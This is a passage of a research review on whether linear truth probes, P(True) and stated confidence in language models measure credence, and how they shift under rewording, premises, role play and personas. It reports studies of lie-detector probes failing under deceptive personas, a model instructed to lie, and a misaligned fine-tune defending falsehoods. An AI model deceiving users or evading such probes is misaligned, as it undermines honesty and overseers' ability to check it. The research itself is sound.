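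Interventions also affect accuracy on questions about common misconceptions, but only modestly. Cho and colleagues added their probe's direction to the hidden states of Qwen2-7B while it answered 617 TruthfulQA questions. The error rate was 56% without the intervention, 52% with the strongest push towards "correct" and 61% with the strongest push the other way. Random directions of the same strength changed it by less than one percentage point. In all six models tested, the error rates under the two strongest pushes differed by between 3 and 10 points.

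In a separate test, Cho and colleagues removed the direction from the hidden states, after which new linear probes could detect correct answers no better than chance. This shows that the direction contained the information a linear probe needs, but not that the model needed it to answer.

These experiments are the best evidence that truth probes detect more than a pattern in the labels. If a direction had no role in the model's processing, moving activations along it should have no more effect than moving them along a random direction. But changing several of the rival features could have the same effect. A model that relied on what most people believe would also answer differently if someone altered its representation of popular opinion. Success with one direction also does not carry over to others, as Ying and colleagues found with their general and specific truth directions.

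### Which rewordings would expose the wrong feature?

Suppose that a probe responds partly to truth and partly to how familiar a sentence sounds:

score = σ(t + 2f)

Here t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and f is the sentence's familiarity. "Paris is in France" is true and familiar (f = 1), while "Paris is in Germany" is false and unfamiliar (f = −1). A clumsy rewording lowers f by 1 for both. Negating both sentences swaps which one is true, but "Paris is not in France" still sounds more familiar than "Paris is not in Germany", because "Paris" and "France" often occur together.

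| Wording | True statement | False statement | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Equally familiar paraphrase | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Clumsy paraphrase | 0.73 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Negation | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |

This probe would appear perfectly stable in a study that used only fluent paraphrases. Clumsy paraphrases would shift its scores without changing the gap between true and false statements, and negations would reverse which of the two scored higher. Mahaut and colleagues generated their paraphrases with a language model, which usually writes fluently, so their test sets are unlikely to reveal much dependence on familiarity. The typos and unusual word orders that Haller and colleagues introduced are better suited to revealing it.

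Probes that relied on other features would fail under different changes. A probe that relied on an answer's last word could score two equally natural paraphrases differently, such as "Concave lens" and "Concave". A probe that tracked whether an answer followed the prompt's instructions would give steady scores across paraphrases of a bare statement, but its scores could reverse when the prompt imposed a format.

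A probe that tracked popular belief would be the hardest to detect by rewording, because what people believe about a claim does not depend on its wording. Its scores should survive paraphrase, translation and clumsy phrasing, and should reverse correctly under negation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) acknowledges that its truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, particularly on falsehoods that people in an earlier era accepted. The paper also describes a probe trained to separate those falsehoods from ones that people of the era would have rejected. This probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is some evidence that truth and past popular belief are distinct in the model, although two probes with nearly perpendicular directions can still give similar scores. To tell whether a probe follows popular belief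 or the model's own verdict, researchers have to change which claims they test.

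## Do probe readouts hold steady when the context changes?

The text before a claim can supply evidence about it or set a role for the model, and a credence should change only in response to the evidence. If someone with a credence of 0.5 in a claim reads a report that is nine times as likely to appear if the claim is true than if it is false, their credence should rise to 0.9. An instruction to play a flat-earther should not change a credence about the Earth's shape, because the instruction contains no information about the Earth.

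Many contexts contain both evidence and an invitation to play along. For example, a user who insists over several messages that the model is conscious is giving testimony, which is weak evidence, but is also inviting the model to act as if it were conscious.

### Relevant and irrelevant premises

*Truth-value judgment in language models* focuses on context that supplies evidence. It tested four Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, mainly on school science questions. One question asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight, and the hypothesis to be scored is that a particular answer, such as "June", is correct. The researchers placed premises before the hypothesis, such as "December is during the winter for New York", and stated that each was correct or incorrect. They also tried unrelated premises and premises made of random letters.

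How a score should respond depends on how far the model trusts the text. A conditional belief takes the text at its word, so a supporting premise raises the score and the denial of that premise does not. A marginal belief relies on the model's own view of the premise, so the score is the same whether the text affirms or denies it. The paper treats both as legitimate and measures departures from each. With p(h) as the score without a premise, and q⁺ and q⁻ as the affirmed and denied premise, the premise effect is

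PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

and the four errors are

E1 = |p(h; random letters) − p(h)| / |PE|

E2 = |p(h; unrelated premise) − p(h)| / |PE|

E3 = max{(p(h; q⁻) − p(h)) / PE, 0}

E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

E3 is the error for a conditional belief, and E4 is the error for a marginal one. Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.5 alone, 0.8 after a supporting premise, 0.6 after that premise is denied, and 0.7 after an unrelated premise. Then PE is 0.3, E2 is 0.67, E3 is 0.33 and E4 is 0.67. If E1 or E2 is 1, irrelevant text moves the score as much as relevant text does.

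The table shows results for Llama2-7B. The output row uses the model's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect", rescaled to sum to 1, so it closely resembles P(True). The probe rows use logistic regression at the layer with the lowest overall errors.

| | Average score, supported hypotheses | Average score, contradicted hypotheses | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
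| Probe trained without premises | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Probe trained with premises | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Both probes responded to evidence in the right direction, and more strongly than the output did. But random letters moved the first probe's scores nearly as far as a relevant premise. Training with premises roughly halved this error, and the 13-billion-parameter model was not consistently better. The errors may look somewhat worse than they are, because they are measured relative to the effect of the relevant premise, which is sometimes tiny, although the researchers trimmed extreme values. Some of the "unrelated" science premises also came from a list of potentially relevant ones, but that can't explain the effect of random letters.

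On these questions, the probes' scores behaved more like conditional beliefs than marginal ones. For the probe trained with premises, E3 was 0.08 and E4 was 1.16, so its score depended heavily on whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. In OLMo, instruction tuning strengthened this dependence in the later layers, perhaps because it teaches a model to accept what the prompt asserts. The researchers also looked for a layer where a probe would be accurate but ignore the premises, but found none. Such a probe would have measured what the model believed before it read the premises.

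Shifting a premise's hidden states along a truth direction, as described in the previous section, changed the probe's scores for later hypotheses by at most about ten percentage points in Llama2-13B.

### How context turns the truth direction

Context can change the direction that separates true from false, as well as where a particular claim falls along it. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured this in four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they subtracted the hidden state before a false completion from the one before a true completion, once with context and once without. If v is the difference with context, and w is a probe of length 1 that points along the difference without context, then

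w·v = |v| cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two differences. Suppose context makes the difference 20% longer but turns it by 60 degrees. A frozen probe then finds only 0.6 of the original gap between true and false. Beyond 90 degrees the gap becomes negative, and the probe scores the false completion higher.

In all four models, the two differences were almost perpendicular in early layers and became more similar in middle layers. Passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, contradicting passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did, while agreeing passages turned it about as much as random text did, or less. Context also usually increased the separation between true and false.

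A larger turn after contradicting evidence doesn't by itself show that the model changed its assessment of the statement. Adarsh and colleagues told the model in each prompt whether to support or refute the statement, so the difference in angle partly reflects these opposite instructions. Neither the angle nor the length consistently predicted how the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" would change.

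### A hundred statements about places that don't exist

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger difference between probes and outputs. The study tested 21 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with about 3 to 72 billion parameters, on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Each topic included true statements, false statements and two kinds that are neither. Fictional statements come from well-known stories ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean"), while synthetic statements use invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates").

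The experiment tests whether ordinary true statements are still accepted as true when fictional or synthetic statements also count as true. For the probe, the researchers relabeled the fictional or synthetic statements as true and retrained it. For the model's answers, they put 100 of these statements at the start of the prompt, then asked whether a test statement was true, false or neither. In both cases they measured the retraction rate, which is the share of initially accepted true statements that were no longer accepted after the change.

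| Median retraction rate | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, after synthetic statements that resemble real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Answers, after synthetic statements that resemble fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| Answers, after fictional statements | 27% | 34% |
| Answers, after fictional statements that hold in their story | 17% | 29% |
| Retrained probe, all conditions | under 2% | under 8% |

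For medicines, the probe's rate stayed under 4%. Unlike the test of the models' answers, the probe test adds no context. Every true statement keeps the same hidden state, and only the classifier changes. The low rates therefore show that the boundary around true statements is insensitive to the new labels, not that the models' internal beliefs held steady while their answers changed sharply. A comparable test would put the 100 statements before each claim and apply the original probe, without retraining it, to the new hidden states.

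The results for the answers are still striking, because a list of imaginary cities is no evidence about whether Surat is in India. Dies and colleagues attribute the larger effect of synthetic statements to their unfamiliarity. They estimated familiarity from the probability that each model assigned to the names and terms in a statement. On average, true statements were the most familiar, followed by false, fictional and synthetic ones. Spelling is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers matched the frequencies of letter pairs across the groups. The statements that models stopped treating as true also tended to involve rare words, technical terms or ambiguous names, such as Lima, a city in both Peru and Ohio.

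Unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation. A hundred lines of nonsense could also lead the model to process the prompt as a game or a trick. The retraction rate counts a switch from "true" to "neither" as a retraction, and it misses any change that doesn't cross the threshold. Some of the same researchers later proposed a graded measure of belief stability that captures these smaller changes.

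### Opposite day

Giving the model a role is a cleaner test of whether probe readouts move when they shouldn't. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They wrote yes-no questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "Yes" correct as often as "No". They presented each question once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No", then trained a logistic regression on the hidden state at the reply to separate factual from nonfactual answers.

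To track this separation they used a margin score, which is a difference between probe scores and not the logit margin of the model's output:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before the sigmoid, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the nonfactual one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −5. The margin depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores, so a shift that affects both equally cancels out.

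The researchers then told the model that it was opposite day and to answer every query with the opposite of the real answer. They followed this with two examples, including a reply that the Earth is about a million times larger than the Sun. The probe had cleanly separated factual and nonfactual answers in an empty prompt. The instruction weakened the separation, and the examples reversed it, with nonfactual answers scoring higher. A direction fitted to ethical questions also reversed, and Qwen3 14B showed the same pattern with more noise.

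The prompt contains no evidence about sound or planets, so the readout from a probe of the model's credence should not have changed. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer was appropriate in the situation, because in ordinary prompts the appropriate answer is also the factual one. They therefore fitted a new direction to the same questions in both empty and opposite-day prompts, requiring it to score the factual answer higher in both.

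### The refitted direction in conversation

The new direction passed the test it was built for but failed in two longer, scripted conversations. In one, taken from an earlier paper, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The researchers inserted these conversations into Gemma's context as if Gemma had written the replies, then asked it about the topic of the conversation and about general facts.

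The margin stayed roughly the same for general facts but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic. The reversal began at the layers where factuality first became decodable, a little over a third of the way through the model, and persisted in later layers. It also appeared when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation.

The model's answers changed too:

| Accuracy of Gemma's answers | Empty prompt | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
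|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Facts about the model itself | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Questions about consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Questions about chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

In both conversations, the probe was no steadier than the output. Both favored factual answers to general questions, but not to questions about the topic under discussion. The exception is the opposite-day column, where the refitted probe still ranked factual answers higher even though the model answered most general questions wrongly. The consciousness labels are open to dispute because they count a denial of subjective experience as factual, which is one reason the more extreme chakras conversation was included.

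Several variations suggest that the role matters more than the subject. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. When the researchers added to the chakras conversation an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies, the margin partly recovered but did not rise above zero. At the same time, the margin for general facts unexpectedly shrank, but the model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so in this case the output was steadier than the probe.

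Openly fictional stories had much less effect. After the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the Sun, the margin for questions on that topic hardly changed. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name changed it somewhat more, but far less than the conversation about consciousness did. There were only two stories, and they differed from the conversations in other ways besides being openly fictional. Smaller versions of Gemma also changed less. The 12-billion-parameter model showed weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little reliable change.

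Contrast-consistent search, which fits a probe without labels, had the same problem. The directions it found often scored at or below chance on the conversation's topic, and after a conversation they often misclassified even general facts.

A role can affect stated confidence as well. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), a Qwen model instructed to tell falsehoods answered questions and then reported how much it believed its answers. For answers the researchers had not flagged as deceptive, reported belief averaged between 0.06 and 0.57, depending on the condition. It rose to between 0.47 and 0.94 when the model saw the same answers in a fresh context without the role.

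### Did the credence change, or the meaning of the direction?

A probe's readout may invert during a conversation because the model's credence changed and the probe correctly tracked the change. It may also invert because the direction the probe reads no longer represents truth in that context, even if the model's credence stayed the same.

A small example shows how the second explanation could produce everything Lampinen and colleagues observed. Suppose the hidden state at an answer records three things, each as 1 or −1: whether the answer is true, whether the prompt calls for it, and whether the character the model is playing would accept it. The table gives these values for the factual answer and its score under two probes. Probe A has weights of 1, 2 and 0 on the three values, and probe B has weights of 1, 0 and 2.

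| | True | Called for | Accepted by the character | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Opposite day | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Role play, general fact | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Role play, topic of the conversation | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The nonfactual answer has the opposite values, so a negative score means the probe scores it higher than the factual one. Probe A behaves like the original direction and probe B like the refitted one. Opposite day separates truth from the answer the prompt calls for. It can't separate truth from what the character accepts, because a person who plays along still knows the facts. Both probes invert on the conversation's topic, even though the first entry never changes.

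How to interpret the third entry depends on what counts as a model's belief. If a model's belief is just what its current character accepts, then probe B has correctly detected a change of credence. Lampinen and colleagues prefer to describe the change as role play, partly because the margin swings so quickly when the speaker changes. Either way, a credence that reversed with every message of an argument, without new evidence, would be of little use as a credence.

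Experiments with personas in system prompts (instructions given before the conversation starts) offer better support for the second explanation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* used 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, among them a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a party member from Orwell's *1984*. The researchers collected each model's true answers as an ordinary assistant and its false answers in character. They first scored each answer under the prompt that had produced it. Since the prompt then gives away the label, they also scored both answers under the persona's prompt. These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

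| Training data for the probe | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under the persona's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| True and false statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| Statements in chat format, plus questions with an instruction to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

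All four probes were applied to the same answers under the same persona prompts, yet two fell below chance and two hardly changed. The hidden states still separated true answers from false ones, so the drops below chance must come from what those two probes had learned. As with Jayabahu's results, this doesn't prove that the model still believed the facts.

The last probe in the table resembles the refitted direction, since both were trained on prompts that require wrong answers. The last probe's AUROC never fell below 0.900 in the three models tested, including Gemma 3 27B, where the refitted direction inverted. The two probes differed in training topics and token position. The contexts differed too, as a one-line persona prompt is a weaker influence than several turns in which the model has already spoken in character. Neither paper tested the more robust probe on the long conversations,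 which would be the most direct way to find out whether those hidden states still separate the facts.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* also found little internal change from a persona prompt. When Llama 3.3 70B played historical figures such as Darwin, it adopted the identity in every test. Falsehoods the figure would have believed scored slightly higher on the probe than comparable ones the figure would have rejected, but the probe still placed both on the false side. The statements appeared in the user's message, but moving them to the model's own turn did not significantly change the results.

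The same paper used behaviour to test whether a model had come to believe a falsehood. The researchers made the model assert a false claim, then challenged it or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. After fine-tuning on a persona, Llama defended the persona's false beliefs only 14% of the time, and the probe scores for those beliefs had moved 5% of the way from false to true. A version trained to be broadly misaligned defended false claims 56% of the time and reasoned from them 82% of the time. Its probe scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities had moved 28% of the way. These changes came from training, not context, but the same tests could show whether a conversation had changed a model's credence. If the chakras conversation changed Gemma's credence, Gemma should defend its new claims when challenged and draw conclusions from them. Its self-criticism doesn't show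 whether this happened, because the researchers scripted that reply.

Other evidence suggests that directions can change meaning. Lampinen and colleagues pushed hidden states along a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" in an empty prompt. The same push still made "Yes" more likely after the consciousness conversation, but it made "No" more likely after the chakras conversation. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that directions for traits such as assertiveness differ between personas, and that how well probes work varies accordingly.

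A probe can also follow the answer a model settles on, as we would expect if both reflected a change in the model's credence. *Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe on the first turn of a dialogue, then applied it unchanged after the user's next message. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score moved with the answer the model kept. This evidence is correlational, though, and a probe that tracked the answer the dialogue called for, rather than the model's credence, would show the same pattern.

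When a short prompt gives the model a persona, the evidence favours a change in what some probes measure over a change in the model's credence. In long conversations, either explanation could be right, and we can't tell which from a frozen probe. Testing the probe on general facts wouldn't settle the question either, because in Gemma the scores for those facts looked normal even though the scores for the conversation's topic had reversed.

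## What would a stable readout show about credence?

If a probe gave every rewording of a claim the same score, and changed its scores only when the context supplied evidence, it would pass all the stability tests described so far. Its score might still not be the model's credence, because staying the same under rewording is not enough to make a score a credence. Philosophers disagree about what else is required.

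### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation inside a model must meet to count as belief-like. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Does stability under rewording support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The scores are mostly right about claims the model should know | No |
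| Coherence | Equivalent sentences get the same score, and the scores obey the laws of probability | The first half only |
| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works on every subject | No, this takes tests on new subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the representation to produce its output | No |

Accuracy is a condition because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to assume that the speaker is right about obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, but doesn't have to assume the same about monetary policy.

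A coherent readout should give the same score to sentences that describe the same situation, such as "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup". Its scores for different claims must also be consistent with each other. A readout that always returns 0.5 handles paraphrases and negations consistently, but it gives 0.5 each to Paris being in France, in Spain and in Italy. At most one of these claims can be true, so their probabilities should sum to no more than 1, but the scores sum to 1.5.

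Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers could not decode those beliefs on subjects they had no labels for.

Interventions on hidden states, like those of Marks and Tegmark, can test whether a model uses a representation. If a model recommends an umbrella for a rainy day, researchers could shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and see whether it now recommends a newspaper. But behaviour depends on aims as well as beliefs. A model trying to inform and one trying to deceive both benefit from true beliefs, but they will write different things.

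Stability under rewording therefore supports half of one condition, coherence. Even complete coherence would not show that the readout measures credence, because other features it might measure instead, such as popular opinion, can also be coherent.

### Can training create the stability?

Researchers can make a readout steadier without changing the model. For example, they could use another program to rewrite every claim in a standard form before measuring P(True). All versions of a claim would then get the same score, but the model would respond to the original versions as inconsistently as before. Similarly, if researchers train a probe to give paraphrases equal scores, its steadiness may come from that training and not from anything in the model.

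The usual reply is that training can only exploit a signal already in the hidden states, because it adjusts the probe's weights without adding information about the claim. If no information about truth remained when a claim was reworded, the probe could become stable only by giving every claim nearly the same score or by tracking something irrelevant, such as the topic. In either case, its AUROC on new claims would be about 0.5. A probe that is both stable and accurate on new claims must therefore be using information in the hidden states.

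This reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the model has a single, stable representation of the claim. A probe trained on several wordings can give them all similar scores even if the model represents the claim differently in each, just as a probe trained on several tasks can combine unrelated directions. The problem would show up only if the probe were tested on a wording left out of its training.

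The best evidence for the reply therefore comes from probes that were not trained on paraphrases. Cho and colleagues tested one such probe on paraphrased answers, and its performance fell by only 7.2%. In the part of the hidden state that best predicted correctness, the variance between correct and incorrect answers was 17 times the variance among versions of one answer. But the test was easy, because the paraphrases added openings such as "To be precise" and left the answer itself unchanged.

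### Beliefs that stay probable

Herrmann and Levinstein propose conditions that apply to a model at one moment. They leave open whether its beliefs should also persist as it takes in new information, and they cite the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, whose theory ties belief to a different kind of stability.

Leitgeb starts from the Lockean thesis that to believe something is to have a credence in it above some threshold. Lotteries are a problem for this thesis. If exactly one of 100 tickets will win, a credence of 0.99 that ticket 1 will lose seems high enough for belief, and the same is true for every other ticket. Someone who held all these beliefs would be committed to the claim that no ticket will win, while knowing that one will.

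Leitgeb adds that a belief must stay probable when conditioned on anything the agent does not disbelieve. *A Joint Theory of Belief and Probability*, a set of workshop slides from 2012, defines a closely related property. A claim X is P-stable for a threshold r if

P(X | Y) > r

for every claim Y that is compatible with X and has a probability above zero. Take X to be "Ticket 1 will lose" and Y to be "Either ticket 1 or ticket 2 will win". Given Y, the probability of X falls from 0.99 to 0.5, so X is not stable for a threshold of 0.5. "Some ticket will win" keeps a probability of 1 whatever one supposes about the tickets. The agent can therefore believe that some ticket will win without believing of any particular ticket that it will lose, and the contradiction disappears.

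Philosophers do not all accept the theory. Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, argues that rational belief can't be stably high credence.

For readouts, stability across wordings is different from stability in Leitgeb's sense. A credence of 0.99 that ticket 1 will lose should be the same in every wording, even though it is fragile in his sense. His theory also takes credences as given, so it can be used to determine which credences amount to beliefs, but not whether a probe's score is a credence.

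### A graded measure of stability

Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing, so a single exception disqualifies a belief. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad instead measure how often a model's belief survives. They use the three-class probe sAwMIL and say that a model believes a statement if "true" is the most probable class, and suspends judgement if "neither" is. The statements in these two groups are the ones the model does not disbelieve. The graded stability of a belief P is

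γ(P) = (number of these statements x, other than P, for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of these statements, other than P)

The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements the model believes. If P's probability stays above t given 88 of 100 other statements, γ is 0.88.

To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers give the model a sentence of the form "Given x, P", such as "Given the city of Surat is located in India, the city of Oslo is located in Norway". A second probe, trained on sentences of this form, then scores the sentence. Its training labels follow a rule from the logic of conditionals, under which the sentence takes P's label if x is true or is neither true nor false, and is labeled neither true nor false if x is false.

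The study covered 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and three domains: city locations, medical uses of drugs, and word meanings. The typical model's average γ was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. The probability of P explained only 39% to 47% of the variation in γ in the median model, so γ isn't just another version of the probe's score. Beliefs that were unusually fragile in one model also tended to be fragile in others, although the correlations were modest (medians of 0.23 to 0.31). The study used the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model, so the method could account for some of this agreement.

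Dies and colleagues then checked whether the scores for P, x and "Given x, P" were coherent, meaning that a single joint distribution over the truth values of P and x could produce all of them. At most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent in any combination of model and domain, but most were close. The median distance to the nearest coherent set of scores was 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. A distance of 0.05 means a typical adjustment of five percentage points to each probability.

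Near-coherence is weaker evidence of credences than it may seem, because the probes' training labels were coherent. A pair of probes that reproduced those labels well would give nearly coherent scores even if the model had no conditional credences, so the objection about trained invariance applies here too. The scores were less consistent where training did not impose a rule. In a second version of the measure, a probe scored "x and P" differently from "P and x". Herrmann and Levinstein give this kind of reversal as an example of a change that should make no difference.

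The conditional score also behaves differently from an ordinary conditional probability. By the labelling rule, "Given x, P" is true only if P is true, so its coherent score can never exceed P's own, whereas real evidence can also raise a probability. The rule also means that, if the scores were fully coherent, the model's weakest belief, whose score is exactly t, would have a γ of 0 whatever it was about. Dies and colleagues present the score as a working estimate, not as the exact conditional probability.

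Their most useful test compares γ with behaviour. They paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different values of γ, asked the model whether each was true or false, and then challenged its answer three times. They measured movement as the average size of the change, from one step to the next, in the probability of the model's first answer. If that probability went from 0.90 to 0.80, then to 0.85, then to 0.70, the movement would be 0.10.

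The less stable beliefs moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and domain. The differences were small, with medians between 0.011 and 0.026, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations. But γ comes from a probe and the movement comes from the model's answers, so the result suggests that γ has some connection with what the model does, although a pattern across statements can't show that the model relies on what the probe measures.

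### Does the model act on its confidence?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses interventions to test whether language models act on their confidence. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions and measured their confidence, then asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option. In GPT-4o, confidence from the first round predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty or any other factor they tested.

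They then changed the confidence of Gemma 3 27B directly. They subtracted its average hidden state on 25 low-confidence questions from its average on 25 high-confidence ones, then added or subtracted the difference while the model answered new questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of these new questions. The strongest change towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest change towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

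A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26.2% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. The first figure is partly a result of the method, because the measure of confidence included the probability of the abstain option, and a model that gives an option a lower probability will choose it less often. Verbal confidence avoids this problem because the researchers asked for it separately, before abstaining was an option. It predicted abstention in all four models tested, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities, but this evidence is only correlational.

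Gemma's hidden state just before its answer explained 58% of the variation in its token confidence and 39% in its verbal confidence. The researchers conclude that both are partial readings of a richer internal signal. But the same hidden state separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of only 0.59. A model can therefore act on a signal that is a poor guide to the truth, and a probe trained on truth labels is not designed to find that signal.

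The wording of the prompt mattered even here. When the researchers told Gemma to abstain below a stated level of confidence, their original prompt had little effect. But with 13 of the 20 paraphrases they tried, Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time when the required confidence was 100%. So even if an internal signal is steady, how much it affects behaviour could depend on how the prompt is phrased.

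*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a looser connection between what probes can read and what a model does. In the study, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, navigated a small text maze. A probe of its hidden states near the end of a stretch of reasoning predicted how settled it was on a move, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the predicted and actual values. But adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random direction did.

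Replacing the written reasoning with reasoning from another decision worked much better. The model then gave that decision's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made. The researchers caution that the failed edits don't show that the model ignores the information, since other edits might have worked. Those edits also targeted the model's choice of move, not its beliefs about the maze.

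Okcu and colleagues also measured how well the model's moves fitted its beliefs. They used probes to estimate where the model took itself to be, and inferred from its choices how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the model loses by not making the best move:

R = max E[value of a move] − E[value of the chosen move]

Both expectations use the probes' estimates. The average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, but the probe's accuracy in locating the model on new positions also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%.

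The smaller gap may partly reflect the vaguer estimates. Suppose that moving left scores 1 in one position and 0 in another, and that moving right scores the reverse. If the model is 90% likely to be in the first position, moving right scores on average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 less than moving left. If it is only 60% likely to be there, the same mistake gives a gap of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, although the model has chosen no better.

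### Do current techniques track credences?

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally, but that these attributions might be mostly false. Even if models have credences, the usual techniques may not track them.

They mainly object to using token probabilities to measure credence. One problem is surface-form competition, in which probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. Adding up the probabilities of every way of saying yes and dividing by the total for yes and no, much as P(True) does, still leaves out "probably" and "perhaps", which also express an attitude to the claim. Equivalent questions also produce different probabilities, so any choice of question is arbitrary.

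Keeling and Street also have doubts about stated confidence, because it can vary from run to run. The share of matching answers among many samples depends on the user's settings, such as the temperature. They think the right settings can remove this distortion, but they see no explanation for why the remaining pattern should reflect credences.

These doubts are not equally strong. Randomness in a single report is ordinary measurement error, which averaging can reduce. The argument about "Yes" and "probably" shows that probabilities do not exactly equal credences, but a readout can still carry information about a credence. A readout that stayed stable when questions were reworded would answer the complaint about arbitrary questions, but not the other doubts.

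Keeling and Street accept that a probe's success shows that a model's hidden states contain information about truth, but this information need not be part of a belief. In principle, a probe could succeed by detecting what the model wants to be true, if the model's desires happened to match the facts.

The model might also mark claims as true or false, with no degrees of confidence. A calibrated probe could still return 0.8 for some of them, because 80% of the training statements with similar hidden states were true. That number could be stable, but it would reflect the probe's uncertainty rather than the model's. Researchers could test for this by checking whether the model acts differently on claims the probe scores at 0.7 and at 0.9, for instance by abstaining more often on those scored 0.7.

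### An inner state or a pattern in behaviour?

These disputes reflect a disagreement about what a credence is. Keeling and Street distinguish a mentalist view, on which credences are real mental states that help cause behaviour, from a behaviourist view, on which they are quantities an observer derives from an agent's choices. They think researchers who study language models usually have the mentalist view in mind, since those researchers hope to learn something about how a model works from its confidence.

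*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a wider range of theories of belief, ordered by how much internal structure they require of a believer. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to think and feel, in suitable ways. Interpretationists attribute whatever beliefs and desires make sense of a system's actions. Representationalists require an internal representation that plays the right role. According to the paper, almost all of these theories suggest that language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) can have beliefs.

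The theories differ more about how to measure a belief. If a credence is an internal representation, a probe is the right kind of measure, provided that the model uses what the probe detects. On the view that a credence is whatever best predicts behaviour, a probe is not inherently better than other measures, and a good output measure may be better. The latent belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred from outputs alone predicted the strongest models' decisions well, and a single stated probability did nearly as well.

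Herrmann and Levinstein look inside language models for two practical reasons: models offer little behaviour to interpret, and researchers can inspect every number in the network. They do not claim that beliefs always require internal representations. The lack of behaviour has become a weaker reason since 2024, because many models now work as agents that take long series of actions.

Disagreement between the readouts is a problem for both views. *Not One Belief* tracked four readouts through the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. As the user kept talking, stated confidence fell even when accuracy stayed the same, while the average probability of the answer's tokens often rose. P(True) barely changed unless the user proposed a wrong answer. The paper concludes that readouts that respond to different things can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence.

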